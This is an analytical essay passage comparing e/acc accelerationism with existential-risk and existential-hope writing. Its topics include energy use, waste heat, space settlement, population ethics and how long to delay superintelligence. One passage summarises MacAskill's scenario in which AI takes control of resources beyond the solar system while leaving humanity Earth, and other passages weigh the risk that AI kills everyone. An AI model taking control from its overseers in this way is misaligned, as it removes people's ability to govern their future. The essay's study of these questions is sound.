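| Humanity in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
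| 8 billion people at the US level | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 0.79 |
| 8 billion people at 1,000 times the US level | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.09 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 |
| 50 billion people at 1,000 times the US level | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.17 |
| The Sun's whole output (Type II) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |
| A galaxy (Type III) | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 |
| Ord's fourth type | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 4.06 |

Nuclear power doesn't depend on sunlight, and Andreessen calls fission a "silver bullet" and expects fusion to follow. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however they generate it. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) examines how this heat limits the energy a civilization can use while it stays on its planet.

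We can estimate the limit from Earth's heat balance. Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and its temperature stays roughly steady because it radiates about the same amount back into space. Reactors producing 7.2 × 10¹⁶ watts would add 59 percent to the heat it must radiate. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature would rise by a factor of the fourth root of 1.59, or about 12 percent. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), and 12 percent more is 286 kelvin. The planet would therefore warm by about 30 °C, not counting any feedbacks. With 50 billion people, the same calculation gives 375 kelvin, which is hotter than boiling water.

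Waste heat is a distant concern. By the same calculation, today's waste heat warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do. If everyone on Earth used ten times as much energy as an American does now, the heat would add about 0.4 °C, so Andreessen could have set a tenfold target without reaching the limit. Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year on average during the industrial era, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability*, and at that rate it would take around 400 years to reach his actual target.

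Solar panels mostly avoid the problem, because the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. But panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover roughly the whole planet, oceans included, to replace 7.2 × 10¹⁶ watts of fuel. A thousandfold increase for 8 billion people therefore requires moving into space, where machines can collect sunlight that would have missed Earth and radiate their heat directly away. Verdon accepts this, and in the good future he described to Hsu, a "Dyson swarm" of solar collectors orbiting the Sun (named after the physicist Freeman Dyson) takes over much of our computing and spares Earth's resources. Andreessen never connects his energy target with his hopes for space, although he needs expansion into space to reach that target.

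### The "will of the universe"

Verdon's enthusiasm for energy rests on the argument from physics in the Notes, which begins with Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight, food or fuel. When people, plants or engines use it, most of it turns into heat that spreads out and can do little more work. Physicists say the energy has dissipated and that entropy, a measure of disorder, has risen. Verdon and Bayeslord think the universe "exponentially favors" futures with more dissipation, and they want people to follow this "will of the universe". In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon concludes that according to the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically".

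England did prove something, and *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that goes through his derivation line by line, finds no mistake in it. He started from a 1999 result by the physicist G. E. Crooks about how likely a process is to run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. In the opening shot of a game of pool, the balls scatter, and friction turns their motion into heat until they stop. For the shot to run backwards, the atoms in the cloth would have to return that heat in exactly the right kicks to push the balls back into a triangle. If ΔS were just 10, the forward process would be about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. For a real shot, ΔS is vastly larger, which is why nobody has ever seen one run backwards.

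England extended the result to compare two states that a system might end up in. The
comparison applies when the system's surroundings stay at a steady temperature and something outside, such as sunlight, does work on it. A state is more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the system can get into and out of it without many complicated steps, if the system dissipates more energy on the way there, and if the amount dissipated varies little from one route to another. The Notes rely on dissipation alone, but more dissipation is only sure to make a state more likely when the other factors are equal, which they hardly ever are.

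Dissipation may explain little about life. Sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on bare soil or on a tree, though the tree first stores some of the energy as sugar. The total is about the same, so dissipation gives the tree almost no advantage. The essay makes a similar comparison between planets. Mercury is much smaller than Earth but much closer to the Sun, so the two receive and dissipate roughly equal amounts of sunlight. Only Earth has life, and to explain why, we have to study chemistry and temperature, as we would have done without the theory.

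Verdon and Bayeslord also apply the result to the universe, where its assumptions fail. Earth gets energy from outside and radiates heat into cold space, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. If we ranked futures by the entropy they produce, life would also rank low. Black holes hold far more entropy than all the stars, and dropping a tank of nutrients into one produces more entropy than any number of bacteria could by eating them. Nobody in e/acc wants the Earth to fall into a black hole, so producing entropy can't be what they value.

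A worse problem for a movement about speed is that thermodynamics doesn't fix rates. It determines which state is more stable, but a system may take almost forever to reach that state. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, yet diamonds don't turn to graphite on any human timescale. By the essay's calculation, one of the dissipative steps in a population of bacteria could take many times the age of the universe to reverse by chance. Even if physics favored a civilization that spans the galaxy, we couldn't infer that it would arrive soon or that hurrying would be wise.

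A commenter used the story of the doctor and the cancer patient to attack the step from what tends to happen to what people ought to do. The essay makes a sharper version of this objection by pointing out that someone thrown out of an airplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people do have a choice about growth, the tendency toward it can't be as strong as a law of nature, and physics doesn't settle the decision. Verdon wavers on whether people have this choice. He told Hsu that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress", but in the same conversation he described a world government that stops it. These statements are compatible only if progress is inevitable somewhere in the long run but can still fail here, in which case we need another reason to care whether it happens here.

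Verdon's best reply supplies the missing premise about value without assuming that the universe has a will. By 2026 he was talking less about entropy and more about persistence. He argues that people want something to last, whether their genes, their ideas or their civilization. Because their environment keeps changing, whatever lasts has to adapt, which takes intelligence and energy, and people who don't adapt lose out to those who do. His slogan, "accelerate or die", works as conditional advice to help civilization grow if you want something of yours to survive. The missing premise is then just the wish to survive, which most people share. He is working with researchers from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's group on papers that would set out the argument more formally.

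This is much better than an appeal to the will of the universe, but it supports less than Verdon wants. Competition often rewards growth, and a country that gave up on new technology might well end up at the mercy of one that didn't. But growth isn't the only way to last. Horseshoe crabs have been around for more than 400 million years without using ever more energy. Growth can also kill, as 30 °C of warming from waste heat would. And if the goal is to maximize what Verdon calls the "coherence time" of civilization, avoiding extinction comes first, and speed matters only to the extent that it helps with that. Many existential-risk researchers would agree with this but disagree with Verdon about which technologies are dangerous.

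### Energy as a goal and as a means

Verdon prefers to measure progress in energy rather than welfare because he thinks talk about welfare is too vague. He told Hsu that energy, unlike suffering, is an objective quantity in physics. He also objects to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure and minimize suffering, which he says is popular among effective altruists. He thinks pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether we are likely to survive, and that a society that maximized pleasure would end up with slot machines, drugs and virtual reality.

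The worry about slot machines is reasonable, and many philosophers outside e/acc reject hedonism because of it. But energy use is also only a signal. By Verdon's own account, it matters because it goes with persistence, and people can pursue it past the point where the two go together. Physicists can measure energy precisely, but that doesn't make it worth having.

In Hsu's picture of the e/acc ideal, aliens visit, find an "ape-like thing" that has built some cities, and return later to find its successors capturing half the Sun's energy. Verdon agreed that this was a fair account of what e/acc wants. But the aliens would be just as impressed if a dictator had built the collectors with slave labor, because the Kardashev rating would be the same, about 2.03. Verdon doesn't want that future. When he described his nightmare of a total surveillance state, he complained that it would stifle progress,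 but he also rightly objected that "it's no way to live", which has nothing to do with energy.

Under the definitions in the 2015 paper on existential hope, more energy is good only if it adds to the expected value of the future. A civilization that used the whole output of a star but contained nothing worth caring about could still be an existential catastrophe. Truthdig quotes a similar condition from William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, who argues that a civilization twice as large is twice as good if its people are sufficiently well off. Torres thinks the distinction makes little practical difference, since maximizing energy use might be the best way to maximize value, and calls the quarrel a family dispute. This is plausible as long as more energy reliably means better lives, but not when someone has to choose between getting the energy sooner and making sure that the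 right people, or any people, will benefit from it. Accelerationists and researchers on existential risk are arguing about that kind of choice.

Andreessen is closer to Ord than to Verdon here. He wants more energy so that there can be more people with better lives, and he measures it per person. But he also values getting the same result with less energy, because he defines technology as a way to make more with less. He quotes the inventor Buckminster Fuller's prediction that people will eventually do "everything with nothing". Replacing a 60-watt bulb with a 9-watt LED that gives the same light makes you slightly better off and lowers K slightly. Andreessen would expect you to use the savings for something else that takes energy, as people often have in the past. He should welcome the LED even if you don't, whereas someone who follows the Kardashev gradient can welcome it only if the saved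 energy gets used.

The clearest case is computing, where Gurses estimates that engineers have cut the energy needed for one logic operation by a factor of about 500 billion (11.7 orders of magnitude) since 1950. Almost none of this shows up in K. Gurses proposes a combined index that adds a measure of efficiency to K, so that a civilization moves up whether it gets more power or learns to do more with the power it has. This index would fit Verdon's own career better than the Kardashev scale does. He left quantum computing to found a company that aims to make AI much more energy-efficient, and he gave this to Hsu as an example of following the gradient. On the Kardashev scale, he can count the company's chips as progress only by predicting that cheaper intelligence will help people capture more energy later, for instance by solving nuclear fusion.

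### Dyson swarms in business and in forecasts

By 2026, people in business were discussing Dyson swarms. According to Metavert's *Dyson Sphere*, Elon Musk proposes to deploy space infrastructure with electromagnetic catapults on the Moon, a technology Robert Heinlein used in a 1966 novel. Verdon praised Musk's pitch for SpaceX as "straight up e/acc gospel" and saw its satellites as the beginning of a Dyson swarm.

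According to Gurses, the world's data centers drew an average of 55 billion watts of electricity in 2025. Including the fuel lost in generating it, that was about 0.7 percent of humanity's energy supply. The Sun's output is about seven million billion times what the data centers drew. If a company put data centers into orbit that drew a thousand times as much as all of today's, they would use almost three times as much energy as humanity does now, but K would rise only from 0.73 to about 0.79. A Dyson swarm may work well as an ambition for engineers, but investors can learn almost nothing from it about what the company will build in the next ten years.

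In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a July newsletter from Epoch AI, Denain and Ho (2026) complain that hardly anyone has worked out how hard it would be to build things like Dyson swarms or near-light-speed spacecraft. They divide the usual forecast into two claims. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that AI will improve very fast once it can do AI research by itself. The second is that a huge workforce of such AIs could build these technologies within a couple of years. People who make the second claim mostly assume that the only thing missing is enough clever workers. Denain and Ho want researchers to choose one technology and define it exactly, specify the number of AIs, their abilities and the machines they control, and then estimate the time or resources needed.

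They think such work can succeed because it has before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space and that gunpowder couldn't, 41 years before a rocket got there. They admit to choosing only successful examples, and they know of only one public attempt at such work for a world with advanced AI. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labor could build, and found that the system might double in a matter of weeks.

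If energy use grows by 2 percent a year from today's total, it will equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 460 years. If it doubles every month, it will reach that level in a little over a year, and the builders will have to move into space almost at once. Binder's figure depends on robots that can make and install nearly everything themselves, which nobody has yet, and on finding enough material and land at every step. Verdon and Andreessen could make their case much stronger by working on those problems, since Kardashev's types measure how much power a civilization has but don't explain how it could get more.

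## Settling space and who would live there

Andreessen can't reach his energy target without leaving Earth, and Verdon thinks most of the energy worth having is in space. Many people who study existential risk also hope that humanity will settle space, and they often describe it in nearly the same words as Andreessen and Verdon. Andreessen writes that our descendants "will live in the stars". Verdon wants to "spread the light of consciousness to the stars", a line that Truthdig compares with Elon Musk's wish to "maintain the light of consciousness". In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) looks forward to "trillions of years, to explore billions of worlds".

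But they want to fill space with different things. Andreessen wants 50 billion people on Earth and far more on other planets. According to the Notes, "the light of consciousness/intelligence will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates" before it can spread, so machines would carry it. MacAskill wants a civilization that is both good and very large. The scenario about living in space that Duettmann and Erkers published focuses most on everyday life. People live in habitats in space and on Earth, and in spaceships with recycling and fish ponds, and they enjoy zero-gravity sports and a World's Fair. The scenario includes no population target and no plan to reach other stars.

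### Whether the settlers must be human

Andreessen takes his main reason for wanting more people from the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource" because they have new ideas. That reason would support AI settlers just as well as human ones if AIs had new ideas too. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted by Truthdig, MacAskill suggests that artificial general intelligence could make up for a shrinking population, because we could then add researchers as easily as we now make more iPhones. Andreessen clearly prefers 50 billion people to 50 billion AIs, as he insists that the machines work for us, but he needs some other reason for this preference and doesn't give one.

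In the Notes, Verdon and Bayeslord call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat human enhancement as the only moral way forward, and they expect people to look back on that view as we look back on geocentrism. They add that we wouldn't exist if every species among our ancestors had been scared of evolutionary forks. Neither comparison is strong. Geocentrism was a factual mistake, whereas wanting humans to survive is not a factual claim. We may be glad that our ancestors gave way to us, but this shows only that those who benefited like the result. A fork also needn't end in replacement, since humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor and both still exist, though chimpanzees are now endangered, largely because of humans.

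The word "transduced" leaves open whether the minds in the machines would be copies of people or new AIs, which matters to a reader who hopes to see the stars. The movement doesn't seem to have one answer. The remark about forks suggests new kinds of mind, but Truthdig quotes another e/acc text that calls for interstellar transport "so that humanity can spread beyond the Earth".

Existential-risk researchers are less attached to the human body than Verdon supposes. Truthdig quotes Ord's warning that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy", and Bostrom's view that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill goes further in *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines AI taking control but caring enough about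 humanity to leave people a flourishing society on Earth, while it uses the resources outside the solar system. If those AIs flourished on their own terms, he thinks we might regard the result as "still pretty good".

He offers this as a way to limit the damage if efforts to control AI fail, though he would much rather they succeeded. Still, anyone who thinks the settlers must be human would consider it an almost total defeat. On this question, Andreessen is closer to the Foresight workshop than to Verdon, whose view is closer to Bostrom's than to Andreessen's.

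### Whether unconscious machines would lose out

Bostrom's one firm condition is that the machines must be conscious. Verdon and Bayeslord seem to want this too, but they expect it to happen without anyone ensuring it. They write in the Notes that there is "no need to worry about creating 'zombie' forms of higher intelligence", because they expect zombies, which behave like thinking people but experience nothing, to be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage to conscious minds. Someone who valued only the capture of energy wouldn't care whether zombies or conscious minds prevailed, so the reassurance suggests that Verdon and Bayeslord also value something else.

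Verdon and Bayeslord's claim could be true in two ways. Consciousness might arise in any sufficiently intelligent mind, as they suggest when they call it a "phase transition". In that case, there would be no highly intelligent unconscious minds to compete with. Alternatively, consciousness might help a mind compete, but then someone would have to explain what it does that unconscious processing couldn't do equally well with fewer resources. Verdon and Bayeslord give no evidence for either possibility.

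Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described how the competition might go the other way. In his scenario, people can upload their minds, running them as software, and make copies. Engineers then learn to split a mind into modules for arithmetic, language or planning. An upload can rent an excellent arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing any arithmetic. Modules built to a common standard work together better, so they earn more. Uploads who insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, but they fall behind. The others hand over language, and then even decisions about their own lives, until the economy consists of modules trading with one another and no complete mind is left. Such a society could be immensely rich and clever, but "there would be nobody there to benefit from it".

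Bostrom doesn't predict that this will happen, and he allows that a mind of roughly human size might turn out to be the most efficient kind. But showing that something could happen takes much less evidence than showing that nobody need worry about it, so his position is easier to defend. Verdon and Bayeslord also lend him support by describing companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Bostrom observes that people generally assume such organizations have no consciousness beyond that of their members. If so, organizations already thrive in competition without being conscious themselves, though for now they need conscious members. Bostrom's scenario is about what might happen when they no longer need them.

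Bostrom argues that evolution's record on Earth, from microbes to creatures that write poetry, may not show that evolution usually goes well, because only creatures on a planet where it did can look back at such a record, however rare those planets are. He also doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, because minds that could let an auditor inspect them could prove their quality using fewer resources.

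Bostrom argues that any country that gave up output to protect conscious life would lose to countries that didn't. Only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could change the terms of competition, perhaps by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing whole minds. Verdon would hate this remedy, which sounds like the world government he fears. But Bostrom says a singleton could be democratic, or little more than a shared moral code, and that it needn't forbid experiments. Verdon could reasonably doubt that it would stay so limited. Each may be right about the danger he fears, in which case neither free competition nor a central authority is safe by default.

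### Whether a bigger future is a better one

MacAskill's claim that a thriving civilization is twice as good if it is twice as large follows from the total view. On this view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who might never have existed. Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, objects that writers like MacAskill let quantity outweigh quality, and accuses them of embracing what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. A second world has 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a well-being of 1, for a total of 2 trillion. On the total view, the second world is better.

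Tabas goes too far in writing that the case for settlement would hold even if everyone had the worst life imaginable. On the total view, miserable lives count as negative, so adding more of them makes things worse. His criticism fits Jeff Bezos better. Tabas quotes Bezos hoping for a trillion humans in the solar system because they would include "a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins", with nothing about how the rest would live. Andreessen likewise looks forward to the scientists and artists among the 50 billion people he hopes for. He expects more energy to bring both more people and better lives, so he never has to choose between them. But the energy he wants for those people, at a thousand times today's American level per person, could also support 50 trillion people at today's American level. He gives no way to decide which would be better.

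Other theories of population rank the options very differently. A critical-level view counts only well-being above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall. With a threshold of 10, the 10 billion people in the example are worth 900 billion, and the 2 trillion are worth minus 18 trillion. One theory's ideal future could therefore be worse than an empty universe according to another. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by someone at Forethought, uses this disagreement to show how much a settled galaxy might lose if its founders chose the wrong theory.

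### Whether survival and growth are enough

Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by MacAskill, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, makes the fullest recent case that survival doesn't guarantee a good future. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill separates the chance that we survive this century from the value of the future if we do, which he measures as a percentage of the best we could feasibly achieve. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent and the future would then be 10 percent as good as possible, figures close to his own views. The expected value is 8 percent of the best feasible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, while making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80 percent, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large.

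A jump from 8 to 80 would be an existential eucatastrophe as Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined it, so MacAskill is in effect arguing that existential hope deserves about as much work as existential risk. Greaves had wondered whether anyone can bring such events closer. MacAskill shares this doubt and calls it the strongest argument against his position, so he says only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark".

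The argument depends heavily on the figure of 10 percent, which MacAskill and Moorhouse defend in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, do almost anything they like, and no longer fight wars. Andreessen and the Foresight workshop would both welcome it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single flaw could still make it miss most of the value that was possible. It might be too small, if a galaxy of good lives is worth billions of times as much as one solar system of them. It might also rest on a mistake about well-being. People might fill the future with blissful machines that have no friendships and learn nothing, when those things matter, or they might fail to build such machines when bliss is all that matters.

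They illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If four factors are perfect and the fifth is 0.1, the average is 0.82 but the product is only 0.1. With five factors chosen at random, the expected product is about 0.03. These low values result largely from multiplying the factors. Someone who thinks that freedom, happiness and variety mostly add to each other would rate the flawed future 82 percent as good as the best one.

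MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition of value is another reason to hesitate. Under it, the best future is more than twice as good as the common-sense utopia only if a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed utopia. Most people would probably refuse the toss. If they are right to, the common-sense utopia is at least half as good as the best future, and there is much less to gain by improving on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and they could reply that people are bad at imagining how much better a vast future might be. That is true, but it is also a reason to distrust precise comparisons.

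Even readers who reject the 10 percent can accept that abundance leaves some large questions open. If people own digital minds as they now own software, those minds may live far worse than they could. If each one gets a vote, they may soon outvote everyone else because they can multiply faster. Cheaper energy doesn't help with either problem. MacAskill also thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision now "would be a great mistake". That counts against the Manifesto, and against Foresight's scenarios if anyone treats them as blueprints. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible.

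### The long reflection

Ord proposed one version of this in *The Precipice*. *What is existential security?* quotes his three-phase strategy: make existential risk low and keep it low, then hold a "Long Reflection" on what humanity wants, and only then achieve our potential. MacAskill has suggested that the reflection might take ten thousand years, or even a million. Galaxies are receding beyond our reach, but Ord estimates that we lose only about one part in five billion of what we could reach each year. Waiting ten thousand years would therefore lose us 0.0002 percent of it, and waiting a million would lose us 0.02 percent. A delay would hurt people alive now much more if it also held up medicine, but reflection about the galaxy needn't do that.

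One reason to wait before settling space is that we could take our moral mistakes with us. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that people who set out for the stars a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them, and that we might take factory farming. The right way to treat nature is also unclear. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* says it could be an error to spread the suffering of wild animals, or to fail to spread wild animals if their lives are good. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, but argues that AI could fit more than a thousand years of human thinking into a few years.

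A reader of that essay objected that people who reason for a long time without testing their ideas tend to go wrong. If each step of an argument is 95 percent reliable, a chain of twenty steps is right only about 36 percent of the time. The reader would rather reflect and expand at the same time. This is a good objection to philosophy that is never tested, but expanding in the meantime is safe only if people can undo the early mistakes. Forethought expects the first wave of settlement to capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available to us. If the settlers are a thousand light-years away, news of a change of mind on Earth takes a thousand years to reach them, and they may ignore it.

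Verdon and Bayeslord would object that keeping civilization in "static equilibrium" is "a recipe for catastrophic failure", as they put it in the Notes. Bostrom partly agrees, and rejects a "fossilized world" in which nobody may experiment. A long reflection could let people continue science and try new ways of living on Earth, and rule out only what they can't reverse. But stopping the first ship would still require either a very powerful authority or an agreement that everyone keeps.

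MacAskill prefers agreements, and those he proposes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* are fairly modest. Countries could restrict claims on resources in space, perhaps starting only when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's, and the restrictions could expire unless governments renewed them. A new treaty could require international consent for travel beyond the solar system. His nearer worry is that a country or company that seized enough of the Sun's energy could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, since the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. He warns that nobody has examined these ideas in depth and that some may do harm. One advantage is that few people yet have much to lose from them.

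### The frontier and the charge of colonialism

Some critics see the whole project as a continuation of European empire. Soon after the Manifesto came out, an article in The Conversation called Andreessen's outlook "the worldview of colonialism", citing his lines about living in the stars and "bringing home the spoils". The line about spoils refers to invention more than space, since it comes just after he writes that the physical frontier on Earth is closed and the technological one is open. But he did choose the language of conquest, and he also writes "We are not victims, we are conquerors." His patron saints include Frederick Jackson Turner, the historian of the American frontier, and F. T. Marinetti, the Italian Futurist whose manifesto he appears to paraphrase when he calls for a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown".

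*The Colonialism of William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future* makes the same charge against MacAskill, claiming that he favors more humans and fewer animals because he needs to justify "colonialism's greatest dream", the settlement of space. This is a claim about his motives, and his argument could be sound even if the claim is true.

The obvious reply to the comparison with colonialism is that settlers would displace no one, because nobody lives on Mars or anywhere else that we know of beyond Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to this reply when they mention the view that a planet of flourishing lives is better than "the barren rock it replaces". They add that some environmentalists would rather keep most of the cosmos as a nature preserve. The reply addresses the worst part of colonialism, which was what the colonizers did to the people already there.

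Other critics are more concerned with who would benefit. *We the Living* (Ćirković, 2026) quotes several who object when advocates of space settlement speak for all of humanity as "we". Some of them ask which humanity a colony would save, since the settlers would survive a disaster on Earth and everyone else would die. Ćirković replies that humans are a single species and that nobody asked which humanity would benefit from the eradication of smallpox. The comparison is weak, because eradication protected everyone from the disease, while a colony mainly protects the people in it. His better answer is that some disasters would wreck civilization but leave survivors, and an advanced colony could help them. He also argues that people benefit from great projects they take no part in, just as he enjoys the Bolshoi Ballet though he cannot dance.

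Neither reply resolves who would own the new land or who would work it. Forethought warns that if the first to arrive can keep what they find, a tiny group might control most of the reachable universe. Settlers can commit the other wrongs of colonialism even on empty land. The island of São Tomé was uninhabited when the Portuguese reached it in the fifteenth century, and they brought enslaved Africans there to grow sugar. The workers in a space settlement might be digital minds that their owners created for the job.

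## Ending aging and the cost of delay

People could put off settling other galaxies for ten thousand years and lose almost nothing, but someone who is 80 today can't wait even thirty years for a way to stop aging. If researchers found one, finding it a year earlier would save tens of millions of lives. Anyone who expects advanced AI to make this possible has a humane reason to want the AI soon. This is probably the best argument for speed in either group's writing, yet the founding accelerationist texts make little use of it.

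Hope writers often return to aging. In May 2026 Existential Hope published "When aging becomes optional", a newsletter essay written with Alex Plesa, a scientist at the Wyss Institute in Boston. It had published one on curing chronic disease less than a month earlier. According to Roots of Progress' *Alex Plesa*, Plesa took up the subject after realizing that aging is one of our largest biological limits, yet we take it for granted. For an earlier Hope Drop, Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Special with Professor Morgan Levine on the Future of Aging*, the team interviewed Levine, a Yale professor, about what life might be like if people aged much more slowly. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Scenarios* is a recording with Aubrey de Grey, who has long argued that medicine could repair the damage of aging. The Existential Hope podcast has also featured the neuroscientist Ariel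 Zeleznikow-Johnston, who wrote a book on why we should abolish death.

Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) is the best-known story built on this motif. A dragon eats thousands of people every day, and everyone has come to accept it. When engineers finally build a missile that kills the dragon, the king regrets that they didn't do so years earlier, when they could have saved millions of people. The dragon stands for aging, and the moral is that people die when a cure is delayed. But the missile endangers only the dragon, so a miss would have left people roughly where they were before, which may not be true of a failed attempt to build advanced AI.

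Andreessen doesn't mention aging in the Manifesto. He promises that people and machines will find new cures together, but the causes of death he names as fixable are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. Long life comes up only when he quotes Nietzsche on the "Last Man", a timid, contented creature who "lives longest", as an example of what he opposes. He also writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths the missing AI would have prevented is "a form of murder". Verdon and Bayeslord want a move out of biology, which might let a mind outlive its body, but *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contains nothing about people living longer.

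### What a year costs the people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would end all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. How much safer would it have to become in a year to justify the wait?

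The answer depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters for how it affects particular people, here those alive now. If the risk is 10 percent today, an immediate launch gives each of them a 90 percent chance of surviving. If they wait a year, 0.75 percent of them will die before the launch, so to do equally well overall they need a 90.7 percent chance of success, which means the risk must fall by about 0.7 percentage points. The required fall is close to 0.75 points when the initial risk is small and lower when it is large, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

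This calculation assumes that success ends mortality and that every life has equal weight. Suppose instead that the new medicine gives each person 20 extra years. Someone who dies during the delay misses those 20 years. Someone killed by the AI loses them too, along with the years they would have lived without the medicine, about 40 on average. Each death from AI is then three times as bad as a death from waiting, and the threshold drops from 0.75 points to 0.25. People who expect modest cures should therefore be more willing to wait than people who expect the end of aging.

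Whether a year of safety research can achieve such a reduction depends largely on the initial risk. If researchers can remove a tenth of the risk each year, they cut a 5 percent risk by half a percentage point, which isn't enough, and a 20 percent risk by two points, which is more than enough. Two people can therefore agree about how good a world without aging would be, and about whose lives count, but disagree about waiting because they estimate the danger differently.

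### What a year costs if future people count

On the total view, which counts people who might never exist, the same kind of arithmetic leads to very different advice. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins much as an accelerationist might, by arguing that stars are shining on empty space and that every second before we settle it wastes resources that could have supported good lives.

Bostrom bases his estimate of the lives lost on the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours and has about 10¹³ stars. He assumes that an advanced civilization could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. Readers who doubt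 that software can have experiences can use his lower estimate, which assumes 10 billion biological people around each star and still gives a loss of more than 10 trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future would last a billion years, starting it 10 million years late loses 1 percent of it, and a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of never starting it loses just as much on average. He therefore calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. At Ord's rate of loss, one part in five billion a year, the same cut is worth a delay of 50 million years.

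The result depends on humanity being safe once it gets through the present danger. If humanity instead always faces a 1 percent risk of extinction each century, it can expect to last only about 10,000 years, and reducing today's risk by one percentage point is worth about 100 years of delay rather than 10 million.

| Who counts, and what success brings | Cut in risk that makes a year's delay worthwhile |
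|---|---|
| People alive now, if success ends death | 0.75 percentage points |
| People alive now, if success adds 20 years to each life | 0.25 points |
| Everyone who might live, if other risks stay at 1 percent a century | 0.01 points |
| Everyone who might live, if the future is safe for a billion years | 0.0000001 points |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 7.5 million, although a reader could picture the same good future in both. Moving from one view to the other would change a person's position on delay far more than becoming more excited about long life or starships would.

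Accelerationists can still argue for speed on the total view if they think other dangers are large. While people wait for safer AI, they remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent. If such dangers carried an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, each year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to break even. Binder (2021) analyzes this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept even greater risks.

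According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Astronomical waste*, authors who use Bostrom's title phrase now usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from expanding badly, rather than the loss from delay. That meaning fits his paper's conclusion better than its opening, which an accelerationist could quote almost unchanged.

Bostrom also saw in 2003 why the end of aging matters so much to the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy a settled universe, extinction would take about 40 years from each of them. That is a terrible loss, but Bostrom compares it to poverty and disease, so preventing it needn't take priority over everything else. If some of them might live for thousands or billions of years, they have far more to lose from extinction, and also from dying of old age just before the cure. Someone who cares about existing people must then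 balance safety against speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, notes that the person-affecting view favors speed because advanced technology may save people alive now.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

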